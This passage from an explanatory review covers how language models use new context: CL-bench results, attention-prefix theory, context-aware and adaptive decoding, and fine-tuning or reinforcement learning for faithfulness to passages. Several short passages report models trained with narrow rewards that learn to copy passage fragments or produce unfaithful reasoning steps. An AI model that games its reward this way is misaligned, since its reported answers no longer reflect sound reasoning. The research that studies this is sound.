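This seems to contradict *MatheMagic*, in which most models learned changed arithmetic better from a stated rule than from 512 examples. The rule that "+" now means multiplication fits in one sentence and covers every case. A grammar contains hundreds of interacting rules, and a translator also needs vocabulary. The translated sentences supply both vocabulary and word order in a form the model can partly copy.

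### Invented laws and new manuals

The benchmark *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of new material, with 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts written by experts. Some contexts are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others alter real material or draw on obscure and recent sources. The experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. When the researchers tried a model without the contexts, it solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks from memory.

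Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes/no requirements, and a response solves a task only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1 per cent. Ten models averaged 17.2 per cent.

These scores make the models look worse at learning from context than they are. A model that met each requirement 92 per cent of the time, independently, would fully solve only about 24 per cent of tasks with 17 requirements. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers. When people checked 100 of its assessments, they agreed with more than 90 per cent. That is good agreement, but a score this low could still be off by several points.

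In one task, the context was documentation for an invented system that controls delivery drones. The user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and demanded a function to bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the documentation had no such function. But its alternative plan left out the documented request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements. The model could look up what the user asked about, but did not work out what else the documentation required.

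The models misapplied the context as often as they ignored it. Among GPT-5.1's failures, 55.3 per cent ignored something relevant in the context, 61.5 per cent applied it wrongly and 35.3 per cent broke a formatting rule; one response can do all three. The weaker models ignored the context more often, but every model's rate of misuse was between 60 and 66 per cent. More reasoning helped only modestly, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent.

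Scores also varied with the kind of learning required. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks that involved applying written regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent. Models averaged about 12 per cent on tasks that required them to infer a law from data or work within a simulated environment. Longer contexts also lowered scores.

### Requirements that the request leaves out

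CL-bench's tasks appear to contain nearly everything a model needs. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked about 17,500 of the benchmark's grading requirements and traced 95.5 per cent of them to the task or its context. Most were stated outright. Only 0.4 per cent could not be derived, and the rest were too short to judge. Yet twelve methods for organising or refining the context gave little improvement over putting all of it in the prompt.

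A second benchmark, CL-bench Life, uses everyday material such as group chats, fitness logs and the revision history of a document. In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models (GPT-6-Luna, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3 and GLM-5) on its 405 tasks. When answering directly, the models solved 14.6 per cent of the tasks on average but met about 70 per cent of the individual requirements, so most failed responses were partly right.

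In one task, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned that they weren't comfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models replied in chess notation. Qi and colleagues found that, for most requirements, the final request contained less than 60 per cent of the key words. The models met 67.4 per cent of these requirements, compared with 81.1 per cent of those that the request largely spelled out.

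Their method, QERA, has the model list what the request requires, including rules from earlier turns, and what it needs to look up. The model then writes an answer from the whole conversation, checks it against the same list using quotations, and fixes whatever fails. This raised the average to 21.0 per cent. On GPT-6-Luna, almost 90 per cent of the improvement came before the checking stage. The larger part came from a fixed set of instructions, such as including every item that qualifies and looking for later corrections. A user can get some of this benefit by repeating earlier rules in the final request and asking the model to list the requirements first.

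The 14.6 per cent average suggests little progress since CL-bench Life came out. Qi and colleagues report that the first ten models tested on it solved 13.8 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best solved 19.3 per cent. Scores have risen faster on *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a related test of how well agents follow instructions in long contexts. No model exceeded 25 per cent when it came out in June, but Claude Fable 5 later reached 36.2 per cent. The tasks are different, so that result does not show how Fable 5 would do on either version of CL-bench, but it is a reason not to treat the CL-bench scores so far as a ceiling.

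### What a prefix can change in one attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) asked whether a prompt can in principle do everything that training can. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, they studied prefixes, which are lists of numbers placed before the input. A developer can set these numbers freely, but a written prompt can use only the numbers that stand for actual words, so it cannot do anything in this setting that a prefix cannot.

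In an attention layer, a token $i$ in the user's text (the content) gives each content token $j$ a score $s_{ij}$. The layer converts the scores to weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the information $v_j$ that the tokens carry:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad t_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Now add a prefix token with score $s_{ip}$ and information $v_p$. It takes a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention, and the output becomes

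$$t_i' = \alpha_i v_p + (1-\alpha_i)\, t_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_{ip}}}{e^{s_{ip}} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}.$$

The prefix adds a term and scales down the old output, but it cannot change the relative attention weights of the content tokens. If a token's attention weights on two others were 0.6 and 0.3, and the prefix takes half of the attention, the new weights are 0.3 and 0.15, so the first is still twice the second. A longer prefix has the same effect, with $v_p$ replaced by an average over the prefix tokens. Fine-tuning can change the attention scores, so it can reverse which of the two tokens gets more weight.

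The limit applies to a single layer. The added term changes the next layer's input, so the content tokens may attend to each other differently there. Petrov and colleagues argue that a prefix still has much less control than fine-tuning. In their experiments with small transformers, prefixes could bring out skills the model had learned in training, and sometimes combine them, but could not teach a task that needed a new pattern of attention.

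A later paper by the same researchers, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), seems to show the opposite. It proves that, with suitable fixed weights, a single attention head can approximate any continuous function of one fixed-length input vector as closely as desired, given the right prefix. For functions of whole sequences, the proof needs more layers for longer sequences.

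A lookup table gives the idea. Let each prefix token stand for a sample point $c_k$ and carry the function's value there, $f(c_k)$. For an input $x$, the head can then produce

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_k \frac{e^{\lambda\, x \cdot c_k}}{\sum_m e^{\lambda\, x \cdot c_m}}\, f(c_k).$$

When $\lambda$ is large, almost all the weight goes to the sample points nearest $x$. More points give a closer fit. None of this depends on the attention between content tokens, so the theorem is consistent with the earlier limit.

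The theorem is of limited use to someone writing a prompt, because it shows that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training produces them. The prefix may also have to be extremely long, since the number of sample points grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and the numbers in it need not correspond to any words. Neither result settles what a large model can learn from a manual, because the first rules out too little once there are many layers, and the second assumes weights that nobody has shown real models to have.

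### Does pretraining set the boundary?

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) use experiments to argue that pretraining, the original training on a huge body of text, limits which tasks a model can solve, whether its developers then prompt it with examples or tune it on instructions.

The researchers compared base models given demonstrations with tuned models given none. In total, they instruction-tuned 90 models, built on Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion weights) and Mistral 7B, using up to 37 tasks from an early Flan collection. If tuning created new abilities, the tuned models should succeed on tasks where the prompted base models fail. Instead, the two groups did well and badly on largely the same tasks, although the tuned models had an advantage on tasks similar to those in their tuning data.

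One of their comparisons separates understanding an instruction from solving the task. They trained a model called SampleGen to respond to an instruction by writing its own demonstrations as well as an answer. They then gave those demonstrations to the base model, and its results also correlated with the other results. This suggests that tuning partly teaches a model to work out from an instruction what a user would otherwise have to show by example.

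The correlation is good evidence that tuning of this kind mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach, but weaker evidence of a fixed limit on what the model can do. If tuning improved every task by the same amount, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly, even though the tuned model could solve more. Some of the correlation could also arise because some tasks are harder than others for any model. The largest model had 13 billion weights and received no reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which many current models have had, so the study doesn't show whether such training extends what a model can do.

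Bigoulaeva and colleagues also use "in-context learning" only for learning from demonstrations and exclude the use of information in the prompt, so their boundary concerns skills rather than facts. This distinction matters on CL-bench, where models' scores rose from under 1 per cent to as much as 23.7 per cent when they received a context containing knowledge missing from their training. Dou and colleagues similarly describe the knowledge as new but the reasoning that applies it as the model's own.

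The flipped and arbitrary labels discussed earlier are in between, since the model learns a new rule but applies it to a distinction it can already make, such as between good and bad reviews. Translation from Kalamang is harder to classify. Nobody would have called it an existing skill, but the model already knew English, had seen many other languages, and could match patterns in translated sentences. The boundary claim is hard to test on such a task because almost any success can be attributed to some related ability from pretraining.

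### When the prompt is gone

What a model learns from its prompt lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. If a user pastes in the news about Ortega and later starts a new conversation, the model will name Berg again. The same can happen within a long conversation if the software drops the earliest messages to make room.

Some assistants appear to remember past conversations. Usually the software has saved notes and put them back in the prompt, so the model's weights haven't changed. Such a system can fail by saving the wrong information or by not retrieving the right note.

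Keeping the earlier material in the prompt can work better than condensing it. Snorkel AI's Continual Learning Bench gives systems 301 related tasks in six sequences and rewards those that improve with experience. Plain in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, with an average reward of 0.196. With GPT-5.4, in-context learning scored 0.189, the memory add-on Mem0 0.148 and a "notepad" version 0.104. The notepad version cost less to run, $14.28 against $18.39. The differences are small and come from only six sequences, and a long enough history would not fit in the prompt.

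Because a prompt is temporary, a user can withdraw a mistaken update by deleting it, and one customer's documents do not affect another customer's answers. Fine-tuning guarantees neither, and Zhou and colleagues found that a model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it without the text that came before it. A fact that may change again next year, such as who heads a company, is easier to keep correct in a dated document that the software adds to every relevant prompt than in the model's weights.

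## Changing decoding or training when the prompt is not enough

Besides rewording the prompt, someone who runs an open model can change decoding, the step that turns the model's scores into text, or train the weights further. Either change can make the model follow a passage it would otherwise override, but often worsens its performance on questions it already handled well.

### Subtracting the model's memory

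Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once without, and favours tokens that the passage made more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, define the new probability of a token $y$, given a passage $c$ and a question $q$, as

$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y \mid c, q)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, q)}{p(y \mid q)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

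The ratio is above 1 for tokens that the passage made more likely, and $\alpha$ sets how much the ratio counts. (Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far, which the formula omits.) Taking logarithms gives a rule for the model's raw scores, $z_c$ with the passage and $z_0$ without it:

$$\tilde z(y) = (1+\alpha)\,z_c(y) - \alpha\,z_0(y).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the user asks who runs Halden Motors. With the news item in the prompt, "Berg" scores 2.0 and "Ortega" 1.5, so ordinary decoding gives the old name. Without the item, the scores are 3.0 and 0.0. The adjusted score for "Berg" is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5, and for "Ortega" it is 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 2.25, so adjusted decoding gives "Ortega".

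The item had already cut Berg's lead from 3.0 to 0.5, and the method shifts the scores in the same direction by a further half of that change. Any $\alpha$ above 0.2 would have put Berg behind. If the item had not reduced Berg's lead at all, no value of $\alpha$ would have worked.

Shi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for knowledge conflicts. The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, first with ordinary decoding, then with context-aware decoding. MemoTrap, the proverb test, requires an unusual ending, such as "early" after "Better late than".

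| Model | Substituted names | Altered proverbs | Original passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 3B | 71.4 → 73.3 | 69.2 → 72.2 | 81.8 → 80.3 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |

LLaMA, a base model, gained far more than FLAN-T5, which already followed passages well. LLaMA also gained 10 points on the original Natural Questions passages, so some of the benefit probably does not come from overriding memory. The method also made summaries more faithful. On a set of news articles, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, an automatic factuality score rose from 29.8 to 35.0 for FLAN-T5 11B and from 47.7 to 66.4 for LLaMA 30B.

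### A larger loss on Natural Questions

In *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on the original passages and found a much larger loss for FLAN-T5 than the small one reported earlier. Context-aware decoding cut FLAN-T5 3B's exact-match score from 46.0 to 38.9 per cent, while their adaptive version raised it to 48.8. Their starting score is far below the 81.8 that Shi and colleagues report for the same model and dataset, so the set-ups must have differed.

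Yuan and colleagues also separated questions where the passage conflicted with the model's memory from questions where the two agreed. With context-aware decoding, Llama 2 13B gained 2.1 points when they conflicted and lost 5.6 when they agreed. FLAN-T5 3B lost 16.5 points when they agreed, but it also lost 5.8 when they conflicted and 6.3 on passages with substituted names. Agreement between passage and memory therefore explains only part of FLAN-T5's loss.

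### Why a fixed strength does harm

When passage and memory agree, the right answer scores highly in both runs, so the subtraction takes a lot away from it. Suppose "Ortega" scores 4.0 with and without the passage, while "the" scores 1.0 with it and −3.0 without it. At $\alpha = 1$ the adjusted scores are 4.0 for "Ortega" and 5.0 for "the". The model would write "the", which scored far lower in both runs, because the passage raised its score more.

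Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* that this damage takes different forms in different models. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B answered "Sudan" and then kept copying the passage. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon, answering "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark", and Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores.

On questions where the passage and the model's memory were both right, the method cut Llama 3 8B's exact-match score from 64.8 to 21.3 per cent. The drop overstates the harm because a response that gives the right answer and then keeps going fails exact match, but the truncated names and the underscores are real failures.

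### Letting the strength vary

Adaptive methods are designed to apply the contrast only where it is needed. Yuan and colleagues compare how surprising each candidate token is given the passage with the average surprise expected without it. At their setting of $\alpha = 1$, tokens outside the expected range get the context-aware score, and the rest keep their ordinary open-book score.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *ADACAD*, instead set $\alpha$ afresh at every token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with the passage, $P$, and without it, $Q$:

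$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the passage changes nothing and 1 when the two sets of probabilities do not overlap. These are exact-match scores for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

| Decoding | Substituted names | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8 | 44.6 | 85.7 |
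| Context-aware, $\alpha = 1$ | 77.9 | 36.0 | 40.2 |
| ADACAD | 62.3 | 45.5 | 82.5 |

ADACAD avoids most of the losses but yields only about half of the gain on conflicts. Long answers tend to open with generic words that the passage hardly affects, so for these the team kept $\alpha$ at 0.3 or above.

A classifier can also select the decoding method before the answer begins. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* trains a small network to predict a conflict from the model's attention, and uses ordinary decoding when the network predicts none. With Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy on substituted names from 47.2 to 65.3 per cent and on Natural Questions from 67.4 to 73.4 per cent, but lowered it by 0.6 points on TriviaQA. Training the classifier requires labelled examples of conflicts.

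Results for a fourth method, *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025), are hard to reconcile. It combines the difference between the two sets of probabilities with measures of how certain the passage made the model. The paper reports that Llama 3 8B averaged 71.7 per cent over six sets of questions with CoCoA, compared with 62.5 with ADACAD and 60.4 with ordinary decoding. When Jiang and colleagues retested the method on five sets, CoCoA scored 23.5 per cent and ordinary decoding 35.4.

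The two teams may not have run the same algorithm. Khandelwal and colleagues' published formula blends the open-book and closed-book probabilities, whereas Jiang and colleagues classify CoCoA as going beyond the open-book probabilities, as context-aware decoding does. The published formula also gives the passage less weight as the conflict grows, although the accompanying text describes the opposite. CoCoA's reported gains are not safe to rely on until someone resolves these discrepancies.

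### Decoding when the passage may be wrong

Most of these methods assume that the passage is right. Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can also move the answer back towards memory. It uses a general form that covers both directions:

$$p_\tau(y) \propto p(y \mid q)^{1-\tau}\, p(y \mid c, q)^{\tau}.$$

Setting $\tau$ to 0 gives the closed-book answer, setting it to 1 gives ordinary open-book decoding, and setting it to $1+\alpha$ gives context-aware decoding. At each token, ARR compares the highest next-token probability with and without the passage. It sets $\tau$ to $1+s$ if the passage raises that probability and to $1-s$ otherwise, where $s$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is close to applying Wu and colleagues' rule for choosing between a closed-book and an open-book answer at each token.

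To test it, the team first asked each model every question in three wordings to find out which facts it could recall. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent.

| Model and decoding | Only passage right | Only memory right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, context-aware | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
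| Qwen2.5-7B, context-aware | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

ARR resisted false passages much better than the other methods, but it still failed on two thirds of them with Llama and on 84 per cent with Qwen. It also cut Qwen's score on Natural Questions from 60.4 to 48.4 per cent. Because ARR compares confidence, it shares the weaknesses of Wu and colleagues' rule, including its weakness on facts that change.

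Improving the retrieved passages can raise scores more than changing the decoding method. Yuan and colleagues gave a model the top search result for each question it could not answer from memory. Ordinary decoding and their adaptive method both scored 16.8 per cent. When an ideal filter removed the irrelevant results, ordinary decoding scored 34.9 per cent and the adaptive method scored 35.8.

### Training on false passages

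A developer who can change the weights could train the model to answer from the prompt instead of from memory. Counterfactual fine-tuning trains the model on passages with altered answers and uses the altered answer as the target, so the model can't get it right from memory. Symbol tuning applies a similar idea to demonstrations. It replaces their labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to learn the task from the examples and can't guess it from the label names.

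A model trained this way may learn to copy from any passage, even an irrelevant one. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) therefore adds irrelevant passages to the training data and trains the model to ignore them and give its own answer. Reducing the share of altered passages made the models less likely to follow a relevant passage, and reducing the share of irrelevant ones made them easier to distract. The models did not memorise the false answers in the altered passages. They also learned to follow relevant passages without training on altered ones, if the training passages reliably supported the answers. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that T5 relied more on memory after training on poor search results.

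*DisentQA* (2022) trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. Adding altered passages to the training data made the model follow such passages more often. Adding examples in which the passage contained no answer raised accuracy on altered passages by another 5.4 points, to 85.0 per cent. Accuracy on true passages stayed between 78 and 81 per cent in all versions.

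These results concern answers that the model can copy from the passage. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* studied questions that also need a stored fact, and found that simple fine-tuning taught shortcuts or damaged stored knowledge. Some models kept ignoring the false premise, while others followed the context so closely that they stopped using facts they still needed. Part of the evidence comes from a toy setting with two-step questions, but the Halden Motors question about the chief executive's birthplace has the same structure.

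### Rewarding answers that follow the passage

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to follow passages, with 10,000 questions and no human labels. They took facts from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question for each. Some questions needed up to four linked facts, some came with unrelated passages, and some came with passages that gave false answers.

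For each question the model writes several responses, each with some reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the reward $r_i$ of each response with the others in its group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely. A response earns one point for a correct short answer and one for the right format. It earns a third if the model can still find the correct short answer when the long answer replaces the passage. That last test checks that the long answer contains the key fact, but it would not catch an invented detail beside it.

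The table compares the result, called CANOE, with the original Llama 3 8B and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 questions. The figures are the percentage of responses containing the expected answer or, for summaries, the percentage that an automatic checker found fully supported.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False passages (ConFiQA) | 58.2 | 70.3 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
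| True passages (FiQA) | 59.3 | 59.9 | 84.9 | 79.6 |
| Search results (FollowRAG) | 44.8 | 21.0 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 64.2 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped with false passages but halved accuracy on real search results, whereas CANOE improved results on all four tests. Si and colleagues emphasise that CANOE averaged 73.6 per cent over 11 tests, compared with 65.3 for GPT-4o. Much of that lead comes from tests where repeating a false passage counts as correct, though, and GPT-4o did better on the search results and the summaries. A user who wants protection from bad documents might prefer GPT-4o's behaviour.

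Most of the gain in accuracy remained when the team replaced the false passages with true ones. Average accuracy on the short-answer tests fell from 73.1 to 67.8 per cent, compared with 51.9 for the original model. Recall of common facts without a passage hardly changed, though the team checked this on only one set of questions.

CANOE needed its reward for long answers. When training rewarded only short answers, the model began copying fragments of the passage even when asked for a summary. GPT-4o rated its long responses 23.5, compared with 64.3 for the original model's and 79.7 for CANOE's.

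Rewarding only the final answer can also harm the reasoning that leads to it. *GRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B this way and found that its answers improved while the faithfulness of its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each faithful step improved both. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found the same problem in small reasoning models and recommends rewarding individual steps. Both studies used language models to judge faithfulness, and neither establishes how large reasoning models behave.

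Developers may not need an answer key for every reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) based part of the reward on a judgment of whether the context supported the response. Training with this reward on unrelated questions made the model follow false passages more often than training for correctness alone did, with a slight loss in average accuracy.

### What training with helpful passages takes away

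A model that always has a helpful passage during training has less need to store facts. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They trained the models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight one-sentence documents. In one condition all eight supported the correct answer, and in another all eight came from a different subject.

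Training with the helpful documents lowered accuracy on questions without documents by 1.7 to 6.3 points, compared with training on the irrelevant ones. The drop was statistically significant in four of the five models. The gap between accuracy with supporting documents and accuracy with misleading ones grew by 18.0 to 42.8 points, partly because the models made better use of supporting documents.

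The prompts held only about 200 tokens of documents, so length was not the cause. The training documents were never wrong, so the models were not trained to be cautious about them. Including training examples with missing or irrelevant passages, as the 2022 studies did, might prevent some of the harm, but Uzunoglu and colleagues did not test a mixture that included misleading documents.

How much a model relies on context also depends on which layers are trained. When the team trained only the attention layers of Qwen3-1.7B, the model scored 9.0 points higher with supporting documents and 10.0 points lower with misleading ones than when they trained only the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts. Training selected layers shifts reliance on context more permanently than steering individual attention heads.

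In a separate experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of books, varying how many tokens the models saw at a time. Performance on language-understanding and closed-book questions peaked at about 2,000 tokens and declined beyond that. The largest model had 750 million weights, so the best length for a current commercial model could be very different.

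### Choosing between the remedies

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares several of these remedies on the same models. The table gives percentage exact-match scores on single-step questions with false passages and on SQuAD, where the passages are true. The prompt, from Zhou and colleagues, combines an instruction with "Bob said".

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B, false | Llama 3.1 8B, true | Qwen3-8B, false | Qwen3-8B, true |
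|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 49.0 | 46.0 | 64.2 | 44.9 |
| Reworded prompt | 67.4 | 47.7 | 69.2 | 46.1 |
| Context-aware decoding | 38.1 | 41.8 | 62.0 | 44.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 60.1 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 55.2 |
| ADACAD | 48.1 | 51.2 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| CANOE | 77.7 | 49.7 | 86.5 | 53.4 |

On false passages, the reworded prompt beat all three decoding methods with Llama and came within five points of the best one with Qwen3. Context-aware decoding scored lower than using no remedy in every column. CANOE followed false passages most often, but an adaptive decoder scored higher on the true ones.

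The remedies also differ in what they require:

| Remedy | Access needed | Cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Text only | A few extra tokens | Varies with the model and task |
| Context-aware decoding | Scores for every token | About twice the computation per answer | Damaged answers when passage and memory agree |
| Adaptive decoding | Scores for every token, and sometimes attention | About twice the computation per answer | Smaller gains on conflicts; usually no defence against false passages |
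| Counterfactual fine-tuning | Weights | Altered passages and a training run | Shortcuts and losses on other tasks |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | Several sampled responses per training question | Copying or unfaithful reasoning if the reward is too narrow |

A developer should therefore try the prompt first. For an open model that answers many questions from trusted documents, training is the better choice because it doesn't require a second run for each answer. Adaptive decoding suits a developer who can't train the model but can see all its scores. None of the decoding methods here work with a service that returns only text.

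Whichever remedy the developer chooses, the test set should include questions the model already answers correctly when given a true passage. A test using only passages that contradict what the model learned in training would have missed most of the damage from context-aware decoding.
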